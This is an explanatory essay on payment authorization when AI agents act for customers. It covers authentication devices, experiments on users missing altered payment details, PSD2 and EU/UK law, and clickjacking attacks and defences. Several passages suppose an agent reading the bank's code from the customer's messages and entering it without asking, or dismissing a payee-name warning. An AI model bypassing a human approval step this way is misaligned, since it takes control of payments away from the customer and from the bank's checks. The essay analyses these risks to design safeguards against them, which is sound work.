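The German version of the reader, chipTAN (TAN stands for "transaction authentication number"), fixed several of these problems. Under the 2008 specification that Drimer and colleagues examined, the number from the bank's website begins with a prefix that changes the reader's prompts, so the customer sees "account number" instead of "REF:". The prefix also goes into the calculation, which prevents a code for one type of request from working for another. The bank can add up to seven random digits to guard against codes generated earlier. Later chipTAN readers can read the payment details from a flickering pattern on the computer screen, then display the payee's account and the amount for the customer to confirm.

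A system from the British company Cronto put the payment details in a special barcode, which the customer scanned with a phone or a dedicated device. Drimer and colleagues liked it because it could show the full payment without any typing. Their paper discloses that Murdoch, a co-author, worked part-time for Cronto.

Other banks sent the details by text message. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) explains that the bank texts the customer a code with the details of the payment it has received. The customer compares the details with what they intended and copies the code into the website. When the right code comes back, the bank infers that the customer received and read the message, and treats this as "a genuine intent to confirm the transaction". But the customer can copy the code without reading the payment details, whereas customers using a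 Barclays card reader at least had to type the payee's account number.

IBM's Zurich Trusted Information Channel (ZTIC) was a USB device with a small screen and buttons. It made its own encrypted connection to the bank, and the browser's banking traffic passed through the device. When the customer made a payment, the device displayed the details and waited for a button press before sending it on. Malware on the computer could still request a fraudulent payment, but the customer would see the real payee and amount on the device.

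| Method | Where the customer sees the payment | What ties the approval to it | The agent's £4,800 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time code | Computer | Nothing | Goes through |
| NatWest card reader | Computer, plus four digits of the payee's account in the number typed into the reader | Code computed from those four digits | Goes through, because the payee is correct |
| Barclays card reader | On the reader, as the customer types it | Code computed from payee and amount | Fails if the customer types £480 from the invoice |
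| chipTAN with full display | Reader | Code computed from payee and amount | Fails if the customer notices the figure |
| Text message | Phone | The bank's record of which code it sent for which payment | Fails if the customer notices the figure |
| Phone app | Phone | Code or signature computed from the payment | Fails if the customer notices the figure |
| ZTIC | USB device | The device's own connection to the bank | Fails if the customer notices the figure |

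The device has to control the approval as well as the display. In *Designed to Fail*, Blom, de Koning Gans and colleagues (2012) studied a Dutch bank's USB card reader with its own screen and keypad, which could have been a very strong defence against malware in the browser. They found that a compromised computer could still get the bank card to sign payments the customer had not explicitly approved.

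### Do people notice a changed account number?

Most of these designs require the customer to notice when something is wrong. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested whether customers do. Participants played customers of a simulated online bank and confirmed payments with codes from text messages. In some cases, the researchers changed the destination account number, so the text message showed a different account from the one the participant had intended to pay.

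*Web banking risk down to human error*, from iTnews, reports that the "obvious" attack changed five or more digits and succeeded in 21% of cases, while the "stealthy" attack changed one digit and succeeded in 61%. Alzomai and colleagues later described the obvious attack as changing half the digits and the stealthy one as changing one in eight. They considered the obvious attack the realistic one, presumably because a thief is unlikely to own an account whose number differs from the intended payee's by only one digit. A one-in-five failure rate is still far too high for a check meant to be the last defence.

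Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen (2016), in *Towards a virtual bank for evaluating security aspects*, ran a similar test over the internet, so that people could take part wherever they normally did their banking. Participants received payment requests by email and typed them into a website. The virtual bank then emailed back the details it had "received" with an authorization code. Half the time, on average, it had changed one digit of the account number. One example in their slides is

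NL23SIMB0111882559

NL23SIMB0111882259

where the third digit from the end is different.

*Exploring, Expanding and Evaluating Usable Security in Online Banking* (Kiljan, 2017) gives the full results. The researchers invited 26 students on a safety course, and 20 took part over six days. Ten had to check the details of each payment, and the other ten only had to accept or reject it. The checking group made 68 attempts to approve payments, of which 33 had an altered digit. They caught 23 of these and approved the other 10 (30%). Nobody rejected an unaltered payment. Participants were instructed to compare the details carefully and refuse if they differed, but the instructions did not mention attacks.

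This is half the failure rate for one-digit changes in the earlier study, even though the account numbers were longer. The samples are too small and too different to show that people improved. The same ten people made all 33 attempts, so the attempts weren't independent, and even if they had been, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 47%. The attack was also artificial, since international account numbers contain check digits that would normally expose a single changed digit.

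The order in which people saw altered and unaltered payments may matter more. Six of the ten participants approved at least one altered payment, and five of those six had started with an unaltered one. Three of the four who caught every change had started with an altered payment. Kiljan and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention after they have noticed an attack. That is plausible, although with ten people a split this uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight. If the effect is real, users are less likely to catch a reliable agent's errors, because they may see hundreds of correct payments before the first wrong one.

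Expertise may not help much. In another part of the thesis, Kiljan had seven raters evaluate 12 ways of approving payments. They generally rated devices issued by banks above customers' own phones, except that a text-message system already in use did surprisingly well. One rater explained that he used it himself and didn't check the payment details, because he thought the risk was too low to be worth his time.

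Neither experiment tested a wrong amount. An extra zero might be easier to notice than a changed digit in an account number, because £4,800 means more to the customer than an account number does. But the extra zero might be easier to miss if the customer only checks the name.

### Removing the comparison

Researchers have proposed two ways to get around customers' difficulty in comparing digits. In the one from Alzomai and colleagues, the customer photographs the payment on the computer screen, and software on the phone reads the picture and checks it against the bank's text message. In a trial with 12 people using an iPhone 3GS, 49 of 60 photographs produced usable text, and modern phones should do better.

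The method works against malware that shows one payment and sends another. It would not help with the plumber's invoice, because the agent's £4,800 would appear both on the screen and in the text message, and the phone would report a match. Photographing the invoice would catch the error, provided the agent hadn't supplied the copy being photographed.

The other proposal, "what you enter is what you sign", returns to having customers type the payment details. In *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*, Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen (2016) object that checking makes customers process the same information twice and turns them into an unnecessary risk. In their scheme, the customer enters the payment on a trusted device from the start. The device produces a code containing the payment details and a signature, and the customer types that code into the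 computer. The bank takes its instructions from the code, so the customer has nothing to compare.

The customer's wishes go directly into the signed data, which is as close to intent as any of these designs gets. However, the bank's reply still arrives through the computer, and Kiljan points out that a false message that the payment had failed could lead the customer to pay twice. The scheme also removes most of the benefit of using an agent, because typing the payee and the amount is most of the work of making a payment.

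### The untrusted terminal

In security research, an untrusted terminal is a computer that may misreport what its user types or sees. *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) gives the exact conditions under which a person can communicate securely through one.

Their model has four participants: a person, a trusted device, a computer and a server. An attacker controls the computer, while the other three follow the protocol. The person has no direct link to the server. Every link to or from the computer is insecure, but any link between the person and the device, or between the device and the server, is secure. The person can send, receive and compare messages, join them together, pick out parts and invent random values. The person has unlimited memory but can't do cryptography.

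Basin and colleagues then ask which links have to exist. For a person to send the server an arbitrary message that nobody can forge or alter, there must be

- a route from the person to the server, which may go through the compromised computer
- a direct link between the person and the device, in at least one direction
- at least one link into the device and at least one out of it.

A working protocol exists if and only if all of these conditions are met. For a bank to show a customer a payment reliably, the same conditions must hold in the other direction, with a route from the server to the person.

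One of their examples closely resembles chipTAN. A customer types a payment m into the computer, which passes it to the device. The device displays m together with

c = h(k, m)

where h is a hash function and k is a secret key that the device shares with the bank. The customer checks that m is what they typed and copies c into the computer, which sends m and c to the bank. The computer can change m at any point, but then either the customer sees the change on the device or c doesn't match. Basin and colleagues used an automated proof tool, Tamarin, to confirm that this protocol guarantees authenticity. It doesn't provide secrecy, because the computer sees the payment. For an arbitrary message to be secret as well, the customer must enter it on the device, and there must be a route from the device to the server that doesn't expose it.

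The conditions are weaker if the person only needs to choose from a fixed list. If a voter has a printed sheet with a secret code for each candidate, no one can change the vote undetected, even if the voter's computer is compromised. A bank could issue a similar sheet with codes for "yes" and "no", but if the payment appears only on the computer, the bank would receive a secure "yes" without knowing which payment the customer had seen.

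### When an agent runs the computer

The model applies to agents because it allows the computer to do anything. A protocol that is safe against an attacker who controls the computer is also safe against an honest agent that mistakenly adds a zero to an amount. The impossibility results are less alarming for an honest agent, which will usually pass messages along correctly, but a customer who sees everything through the agent's computer can't tell when it hasn't. Neither a better-designed approval window on that computer nor a memorized password adds the missing link.

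A company that wants this guarantee therefore needs a device or screen that the agent can't control. A second device isn't always enough, because if the customer's text messages also appear on the laptop where the agent is working, the agent may be able to read the bank's code and enter it without the customer present.

The first of the model's two problematic assumptions is that people compare messages perfectly. Participants in the banking experiments failed at this step. Basin and colleagues note that their working protocols never require anyone to remember more than three items plus the names of the parties, but having little to remember doesn't ensure that people compare messages correctly. *Modeling human errors in security protocols* (Basin, Radomirović and Schmid, 2016) addressed human mistakes the following year.

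The other assumption, which is easier to overlook, is that the customer starts with m. In the chipTAN-like protocol, the customer later checks that m hasn't changed. With an agent, the customer says "pay the plumber's invoice", and the agent produces m. The device can accurately display £4,800, but the customer never typed an amount to compare it with, so they have to remember the invoice or find it.

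### Banking and approving on one phone

Drimer and colleagues report that CAP card readers were unpopular when British banks introduced them, because customers didn't want to keep a reader for each bank or take one to work. Krol, Philippou and colleagues (2015), who interviewed 21 UK online banking customers, expected methods with an extra device to create extra work. Using a phone avoids the extra device because people already carry one, and its screen can show the full details of a payment.

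If a customer banks on a laptop and approves payments on a phone, the phone can be the trusted device. Alzomai and colleagues based their security argument on this separation, because an attacker has to compromise both machines at the same time. If the customer also makes the payment on the phone, the attacker only has to compromise the phone. In the untrusted-terminal model, the trusted device and the untrusted computer are then the same machine, so the person has no trusted device to check the payment with.

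Phones keep apps apart more strictly than most computers do, and many store keys in a protected chip. This makes it much harder for a malicious app to steal a banking app's signing key. It doesn't protect the display, however, and few apps used Android's Protected Confirmation, which was designed to do so.

An attacker can compromise the display with an overlay, in which one app draws over another. Kiakolaie (2024) tested a method to help users spot overlays while confirming a bank payment. It worked for most participants, but average detection fell with age, and some found the method mentally demanding. The method adds another check that depends on the customer's attention, besides reading the payee and the amount.

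An agent on the phone reduces the separation further. If it has permission to operate other apps, it could create a payment in the banking app, open the approval app and press "confirm". A fingerprint check would stop it from finishing alone, but the customer would be responding to a screen the agent had opened, about a payment it had prepared. In 2026, researchers returned to the idea of a second device, for approving agents' actions. For an ordinary customer, the cheapest version is to let the agent work on the laptop and keep the bank's approval app on a phone that the laptop can't control.

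## Payment law: authenticated does not mean authorized

Someone has to bear the loss when a payment goes wrong despite codes and approval screens, so lawmakers have had to decide what a customer's approval proves. EU law has treated authentication and authorization as separate questions since its first payment directive in 2007. Britain wrote the EU rules into its own law before Brexit and has kept the distinction.

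### Consent and proof

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, or PSD2 (*Directive (EU) 2015/2366*, 2015), is still in force. Under Article 64, a payment counts as authorized only if the payer has consented to it. The payer and the bank agree in advance what form consent takes, such as a fingerprint in the bank's app or a code from a card reader. If the payer did not consent, the bank generally has to return the money by the end of the next business day.

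Consent is much easier to establish than intent because the two sides agree on the form consent takes. Suppose the plumber's customer has accepted terms under which a fingerprint approves the payment shown in the app. If the app shows £4,800 and the customer scans their fingerprint, they have almost certainly consented to pay £4,800, even if the invoice was for £480 and they didn't read the amount on the screen.

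Under Article 72, when a customer denies having authorized a payment, the bank must prove that the payment was authenticated and accurately recorded, and that no technical fault affected it. Even then, a record that someone used the customer's card, app or code is "not necessarily" sufficient to prove that the customer authorized the payment, or that the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent.

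The word "necessarily" lets courts find a good record convincing. A signature that covers £4,800 and the plumber's account is better evidence than a one-time code that would have worked for any payment. But Article 72 matters if an agent reads the bank's code in the customer's messages and enters it without asking, because the bank's log would look the same if the customer had entered it. The payment is authenticated, but the customer can still argue that they never consented. The bank might reply that giving an agent access to the codes was grossly negligent, but it would have to prove that too.

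### What dynamic linking requires

PSD2 requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. The law firm Freshfields (2026) summarizes this as requiring at least two independent elements from three categories: something the customer knows (such as a PIN), something they possess (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For remote payments, the authentication must also satisfy the dynamic linking rule.

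Article 5 of the EU's technical standards, in a chapter called *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, sets four conditions:

- The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to when initiating the payment.
- The code that the bank accepts corresponds to that original amount and payee.
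- Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

The article also requires banks to protect the amount, the payee and the information shown to the payer throughout authentication. A bank whose app showed £480 while the code covered £4,800 would break this rule.

The standards do not require a particular technology. A recital in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) names one-time passwords and digital signatures among the acceptable methods. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the payer's own device does not have to generate the code, so a bank can text the customer a code as long as it also meets the other conditions.

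Businesses often approve payments in batches. For these, the EBA points to a provision that requires the authentication code to be specific to the total amount and the specified payees. Suppose a company's agent prepares 200 supplier payments and, after the finance manager approves them, a fault moves £4,320 from another supplier's payment to the plumber's. The total and the payees haven't changed, so a code that covers only those would remain valid. Companies that let agents prepare batches would do better to have the code cover the payee and amount of each payment.

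A £4,800 payment to the plumber can meet all four conditions, because dynamic linking protects a payment only from the moment the payer agrees to it. The agent added the zero before that. The rule also requires only that the bank make the payer "aware" of the details, and the experiments with altered account numbers suggest that many customers won't check them.

### The regulation that will replace PSD2

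The EU is close to replacing PSD2's payment rules with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. Negotiators had a final compromise text by April 2026. Berryman reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. A committee of the European Parliament approved the Regulation on 1 December, and a final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The committee's chair said in May that she would recommend accepting the Council's text unamended, so the vote is probably a formality.

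According to PwC Legal, most of the Regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, and its requirement to check payees' names will apply after 27 months. Banks will therefore work under PSD2 until at least autumn 2028.

The compromise text, published in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), separates authentication from authorization more firmly. Under PSD2, a bank has to prove that a disputed payment was authenticated, whereas Article 55 of the new text requires proof that the customer authorized it. Under that article, strong customer authentication is not necessarily sufficient proof. The bank must also ask the customer what happened before deciding that they authorized the payment, and it can't treat silence alone as an admission.

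Under Article 49, a payment is not authorized if a third party initiated or modified it without the customer's consent. The article's example is the use of fraudulently obtained credentials, so the drafters were evidently thinking of criminals, and it is unclear how the wording applies to agents. If the customer said "pay the £480 invoice" and the agent completed a £4,800 payment by itself, the customer could argue that the agent had acted without consent. The bank would probably answer that the agent is the customer's own software and therefore not a third party. If the customer had approved £4,800 in the bank's app, the customer would have little basis for that argument.

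The customer's position may also depend on who runs the agent. A company that starts payments from its customers' accounts at other banks may need a licence as a payment initiation service. The Council of the EU's text forbids these services to change the amount, the payee or any other feature of a payment. If a customer denies authorizing a payment, the service must prove that, within its own part of the process, the payment was authorized. If someone instead gives their bank login to an agent on their own laptop, there is no such company to bear these duties.

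Spending limits are one of the more useful provisions for the plumber's customer. Banks must let customers cap the amount of a payment and must refuse any payment above the cap. If the customer raises the cap remotely, the increase takes effect after four hours, unless the customer has already changed or switched off the delay. With a cap equivalent to £1,000, the bank would refuse the agent's £4,800 payment even if the customer didn't notice the error, while the correct £480 payment would go through.

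### When the payer has been deceived

In authorized push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The criminal might pose as the bank's fraud department, or email a copy of a plumber's invoice with different account details. The payer is present, passes every identity check, sees the amount and account that the bank will use, and means to make the payment, but is mistaken about who will get the money or why. The payment would therefore pass even a perfect test of whether the payer meant to approve it.

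UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body, recorded £450.7 million in losses from this kind of fraud in 2024 and £257.5 million in the first half of 2025.

The leading British case is *Philipp v Barclays*. In 2018, fraudsters convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that they were helping the authorities with a fraud investigation. She instructed Barclays to send £700,000 in two payments to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays phoned her to check, and she confirmed that she wanted to proceed. When she discovered the fraud, she sued the bank, arguing that it should have held the payments back because it had reason to suspect that someone was deceiving her.

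The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in July 2023. It held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's instructions promptly. If the customer personally gives a clear instruction, the bank doesn't have to consider whether the payment is wise. Philipp gave the instructions because of the fraud, but they were still hers. The court let her pursue a narrower claim that Barclays had done too little to recover the money.

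In earlier cases, courts had held banks responsible for payments that someone else had ordered on the customer's behalf, such as a director stealing from a company. The Supreme Court explained those cases through the law of agency. A director has no authority to steal from the company, so a bank with good reason to suspect theft can't rely on the director's instruction. This reasoning doesn't apply directly to AI agents, because software is not a legal person to whom a customer can grant authority in the same sense, and adding a zero to a payment by mistake isn't theft. A court might still ask whether the bank had reason to suspect that an agent had exceeded its instructions, a question *Philipp* doesn't settle.

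The Supreme Court left the question of compensation to regulators, the government and Parliament, and Parliament had already told the payments regulator to act. Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse victims up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five business days. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Firms can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who were grossly negligent, but neither exception applies if the customer's vulnerability contributed to the fraud. The rules cover only payments within the UK, so they would not have helped Philipp.

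Under these rules, the firms must reimburse the victim even though the victim authorized the payment. That seems sensible, because the payer's approval provides no evidence of the deception. The receiving firm must pay half the losses, which gives it a reason to look for other evidence, such as a new account that collects money from strangers and is emptied within minutes.

The EU has been more cautious. In the recitals to the new Regulation, the Council of the EU acknowledges that customers may authorize payments on "manipulated premises affecting the integrity of the consent", and that refunds can no longer be limited to unauthorized payments. But it also thinks that refunding every victim would be very expensive for banks and might make customers less careful.

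They settled on a refund for consumers who are tricked by someone impersonating their bank, using what appears to be the bank's phone number, email address, website or app. The consumer must promptly tell the bank and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to refund the full amount or justify a refusal, and must prove any gross negligence by the consumer.

This refund doesn't apply when a criminal impersonates the plumber. The victim would have to rely on other provisions, such as the bank's duty to check whether the payee's name matches the account number. If the bank fails to warn of a mismatch, it must refund the resulting loss, but a customer who ignores a warning may have to bear the loss. Such checks already apply to transfers in euros. They will work less well if an agent is operating the browser, because the agent may dismiss the warning.

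The table shows the usual result for a consumer who has been neither fraudulent nor grossly negligent.

| What happened | UK | EU, once the Regulation applies |
|---|---|---|
| Malware changes the payee without the customer's consent | Refund, because the payment is unauthorized | Refund, because the payment is unauthorized |
| The agent adds a zero and the customer approves £4,800 | No refund from the bank | No refund from the bank |
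| A criminal posing as the bank persuades the customer to pay | Reimbursement up to £85,000 | Full refund |
| A criminal posing as the plumber persuades the customer to pay | Reimbursement up to £85,000 | Refund only if the bank failed in another duty, such as checking the payee or monitoring for fraud |

### Must the payer approve every payment an agent makes?

Under Article 85 of the new Regulation, a bank must apply strong authentication when "the payer" places an electronic payment order. For remote orders, the authentication must be linked to a specific amount and payee. If the law treats an agent's order as the payer's, the payer will have to approve each payment unless an exemption for low-risk or small payments applies. A user who asks for the cheapest train ticket can't authenticate the amount and payee in advance, because the agent hasn't found them yet.

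There is an exception for payments that the payee initiates without the payer's involvement. For example, a customer can authenticate once to set up a subscription, and the company can collect later payments. The Council of the EU's text allows a similar arrangement for bank transfers of varying amounts. The payer and payee must agree on how often payments can occur and how large they can be, and the payer must authenticate the instruction telling the bank to follow that agreement.

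A landlord who regularly uses the same plumber could probably pay the bills this way. An agent that chooses among shops fits less well because it acts for the payer, so the payer is arguably involved even if the shop technically starts the payment. The articles on consent, proof and strong authentication don't mention AI agents, so they don't settle whether the agent's involvement counts as the payer's.

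Regulators do not appear to have resolved it either. The law firm Freshfields wrote in May 2026 that agents raise challenges for strong authentication under both UK and EU rules. In *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like*, another law firm, Pinsent Masons, expects new rules on consent because the existing requirements "were designed for human-initiated payments". Law firms have a commercial interest in legal uncertainty, but the wording of Article 85 supports them on this point.

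Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) argues that agents turn a one-off instruction into an ongoing mandate, for example to pay every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order. This could leave the customer in a better legal position than approving each payment, even though it sounds riskier. If the purchase order is for £480, a payment of £4,800 is plainly outside what the customer allowed. But if the customer tapped "approve" under £4,800, the bank can reply that they allowed it. A signed purchase mandate could help to prove the original limits. The customer would benefit from such a mandate only if the bank accepted it as the agreed form of consent, and few existing contracts are likely to say that.

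### Contracts made by software

An agent can also make a mistake before any payment, by agreeing to the wrong purchase. Suppose the customer wants one radiator, which the plumber sells online for £480, and the agent orders ten. Contract law then determines whether the customer owes £4,800.

In the United States, the main rules are in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. The drafters wrote in their comments that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. They compared an electronic agent to a tool, whose user is responsible for the results, but foresaw that later programs might act autonomously.

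Section 10 contains two rules for errors. The first applies if the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors in their messages. If only one party follows the procedure, and the procedure would have caught the error, that party can avoid the consequences. For instance, the plumber and the customer might agree that their systems will confirm the quantity in a second message. If the plumber's system skips that step, the customer may be able to cancel an order that a transmission fault changed.

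The second rule protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If the customer personally types 10 instead of 1 on the plumber's website, they can undo the order if the website gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the radiators, and not have benefited from them.

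This second rule probably doesn't help when the customer's own agent types the 10, because the customer didn't make the error. Under the Act, the ordinary law of mistake and any contract between the parties then apply. Even when a person makes the error, a confirmation screen usually removes the protection because it gives them a chance to correct it, whether or not they read the screen. A shop can therefore use the same screen to prevent mistakes and to hold customers to the ones they miss.

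In 2024, UNCITRAL, the UN commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting that countries can enact or adapt. It starts from a similar position. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to take them. The customer can't disown the order merely because the agent did something unexpected.

But the Model Law also has a provision for unexpected actions, which is more useful here than anything in the American Act. The other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user didn't expect it. If the plumber has just measured a one-room flat for a single radiator, an order for ten should look wrong. If the same order came from a stranger through the plumber's website, the plumber would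 have no reason to suspect a mistake, and the customer would probably have to rely on any right to cancel or return the goods.

What a party knew can be hard to determine when both sides use software. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* in 2020, after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to exchange ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, but a majority of the court held that it had no right to. The majority considered what the programmer of the winning side's software knew, because the programs could only do what he had written. That approach is harder to apply to an AI agent, because its developers may never have considered radiators.

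The original £4,800 payment is a simpler case because the customer and the plumber never agreed on more than £480. The plumber owes the customer the extra £4,320, even though the bank may owe nothing. English courts have held since *Kelly v Solari* in 1841 that people can generally recover money they paid by mistake, even if they were careless. The customer would use the invoice to prove the overpayment. A plumber who had spent the extra money in good faith might have a partial defence, but one who had noticed the overpayment would not.

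## Clickjacking: real clicks on the wrong thing

A customer who approves £4,800 by mistake knows that they are pressing an approve button, but a victim of clickjacking doesn't. The attacker builds a web page on which someone who thinks they are skipping an advert presses another site's button, such as "Pay" or "Allow". The person is present, the click is real, and they are often already logged in to the other site. Akhawe, He and colleagues point out in *Clickjacking Revisited* (2014) that the other site's server can't distinguish the resulting request from a legitimate one.

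The site infers from the click that the person saw its button and chose to press it. Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues (2012), in *Clickjacking*, identify three conditions that this inference needs:

- Target display integrity: the person can fully see and recognize the button before clicking.
- Pointer integrity: the person can rely on the visible cursor to judge where the click will land.
- Temporal integrity: the person has enough time to understand what they are about to click.

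An attacker can break the first condition by making the other site's button invisible, or by covering only part of a form. On a checkout form, the attacker might hide the payee and the amount but leave "Pay" in view. The attacker can break the second by drawing a fake cursor some distance from the real one, and the third by swapping one button for another just before the click. The swap works because people need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change on screen. It is similar to a race condition in software, in which a program checks something that then changes before the program uses it. Huang and colleagues write that the race here "happens to a human rather than a program".

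They don't count ordinary persuasion as clickjacking. If a page surrounds an unaltered Facebook Like button with a charity's photographs, a visitor may click it thinking they are supporting the charity. The visitor saw the button and meant to press it, so no browser could detect anything wrong. Authorized push payment fraud works much the same way.

Timing can also go wrong without an attacker. Suppose an agent's approval prompt opens and takes over the keyboard just as the user presses Enter to send a chat message. The user may approve a payment without seeing it.

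### Experiments with 2,064 people

In February 2012, Huang and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 25 cents each to complete a one-minute task. They recruited 3,521 people and assigned them at random to 27 groups, each with a different combination of simulated attack and defense. All the buttons were harmless copies. They excluded 370 people who had taken part before and 1,087 whose Facebook login, required for one of the attacks, they couldn't confirm, which left 2,064.

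In the cursor experiment, a page played a loud video advert and offered a link to skip it. People who followed the fake cursor to the link actually clicked "Allow" on a request to use their webcam. With no defense, 31 of 72 people did so. In a control group with a working skip link and no trick, 4 of 68 also clicked "Allow". Only about half of the control group tried to skip the advert. If the same share of the people under attack tried to skip it, the trick worked on 84% of those who tried.

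The double-click experiment used a copy of the window in which Google asks whether an outside app may access someone's account. The window appeared under the pointer between the two clicks of a double-click, so the second click landed on "Allow Access". This worked on 43 of 90 people, and many of the others avoided it only because the window loaded too slowly.

In the last experiment, people played a game for a $100 prize, clicking targets as fast as they could. At some point, a Like button replaced a target. Many players noticed it, moved the mouse around for several seconds and then clicked it anyway, so Huang and colleagues also counted only the players who clicked the first time their pointer passed over the button. The table uses that stricter count for the game, and its percentages are rounded down.

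| Attack | Defense | People who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Fake cursor | None | 31 of 72 (43%) |
| Fake cursor | The page can't change the cursor's appearance | 12 of 72 (16%) |
| Fake cursor | The rest of the screen freezes when the real cursor comes within 20 pixels of the dialog | 3 of 72 (4%) |
| Double-click | None | 43 of 90 (47%) |
| Double-click | The button does nothing for 250 milliseconds | 2 of 91 (2%) |
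| Double-click | The button does nothing for 500 milliseconds | 1 of 89 (1%) |
| Double-click | The pointer must enter the window from outside | 0 of 88 |
| Game with fake cursor | None | 78 of 84 (92%) |
| Game with fake cursor | Freezing at 20 pixels, a 500-millisecond delay and pointer entry together | 12 of 73 (16%) |
| Game with fake cursor | The same, plus a 500-millisecond wait after the pointer enters | 3 of 73 (4%) |

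Muting the sound or darkening the rest of the screen had no measurable effect beyond that of freezing, although the groups were too small to detect a modest one.

These are good results for the defenses, but the game also had a version with no clickjacking, in which the Like button appeared in plain view as the next target, and 83 of 84 people clicked it. In a version with the webcam's "Allow" button, 69 of 71 people clicked. Even with the strongest defenses, more than 60% of players eventually clicked the Like button. The three conditions held, or nearly did, but the clicks still showed very little about whether people wanted to like a page or turn on a camera, because they were clicking to win the game.

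Asking players afterwards didn't settle whether they had meant to click. Some told the researchers that they hadn't clicked the button and wouldn't approve of liking the page, but the logs showed them hesitating over the button and then clicking it. They may have forgotten, been embarrassed, or never thought of the click as "liking" anything. Someone who complains about an agent's purchase could be similarly mistaken about their own click.

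### Visible for a second, and still unseen

W3C began drafting a standard based on Huang and colleagues' defense. A browser would deliver a click to a protected button only if the button had been fully visible for a minimum time, 800 milliseconds by default. Akhawe and colleagues tested the idea behind the standard in July 2013. They built five games, each showing a copy of the Like button in full for at least a second before the targeted click.

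They divide a deliberate click into steps, which are paying attention to something, understanding it and then acting. Making a button visible doesn't guarantee any of these. One of their games kept players' eyes on one corner of the screen while they clicked in another, and 55% of players clicked the button there without meaning to. Another taught players a quick sequence of movements. The brain has trouble cancelling the end of a practised sequence once it has started, and 20% of players clicked before they could stop. In the other three games, 29%, 53% and 99% of players clicked unintentionally.

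The 99% figure needs care because it excludes players who reported clicking the button knowingly. Of the 568 participants across all five games, 122 played this one, and the exclusion left 71. As a share of all 122, the figure is about 57%. Akhawe and colleagues also chose whom to exclude using the same survey questions that had produced unreliable answers in 2012. Still, even 20% would be a serious failure rate for a payment button, and an attacker could improve on the researchers' simple prototypes.

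### What each defense takes for granted

Many clickjacking attacks depend on displaying one site's page in a frame inside another site's page. The most widely used defense is for a site to block framing, or allow it only on listed sites, using the X-Frame-Options header or its successor, frame-ancestors. This assumes that the site's operators know where its buttons should appear. A bank probably knows this for its approval page, but a Like button has to work on millions of pages, and so do some payment buttons. Framing rules also don't cover separate windows, which is why the double-click attack got past Google's.

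Sites were slow to adopt even this. Akhawe and colleagues cite a study that found no clickjacking protection on three of the ten most popular websites and 70% of the top banking sites.

A browser can protect buttons that other sites need to embed by checking that they are visible. Huang and colleagues built a version of this check for Internet Explorer in which a site marks its sensitive buttons. When someone clicks one, the browser takes a screenshot of that area and compares it with a picture of the button drawn alone. If the two differ, the browser cancels the click. The check took about 30 milliseconds at most. It relies on people perceiving whatever is in front of them, which Akhawe and colleagues' players often didn't.

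A delay before a button becomes active relies on people using the extra time to look. Most did in the double-click experiment, where a quarter of a second was usually enough for people to finish the gesture they had started. Far fewer did in a 2020 study by Hazhirpasand and Ghafari, who used a fast-clicking game to get people to grant webcam access. Without a safeguard, the game worked on 95% of participants on phones and 72% on desktop computers. It still worked on 47% of those using a desktop browser with a safeguard. Each group had only 40 people, but 47% is far higher than the 2% in Huang and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that a delay discards a single stray click, but someone who is clicking constantly will soon click again.

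Akhawe and colleagues concluded that the only strong defense for both mice and touchscreens was a second click, preferably in an unpredictable place so people couldn't learn the movement. Facebook already asked for a second click on its Like button, but only when it suspected fraud, presumably because users would resent it. A second click also becomes weaker evidence of intent as people get used to giving it.

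In 2012, Roesner, Kohno and colleagues proposed a different approach, *User-Driven Access Control*, in which the operating system draws special buttons that apps can place in their own windows. An app that wants to take a photograph includes the system's camera button. When the user presses it, the system gives the app access to the camera without asking separately for permission, because the user has already asked for a photograph by pressing the button.

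File pickers work on a similar principle. W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft on the duties of software that acts for its users, recommends that browsers deny pages access to local files unless the user explicitly selects or opens one. Someone who picks invoice.pdf from a list identifies the file and grants access to it in one action. Secure Payment Confirmation comes close to this for payments, since the browser draws the window that shows the amount.

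System-drawn buttons still need protection against clickjacking. Huang and colleagues note that the original design addressed hidden buttons and timing but not fake cursors. The action must also be simple enough for a button to describe. A camera icon is clear, but no icon can show which 4,000 files an agent is about to delete.

### Attacks from 2024 and 2025

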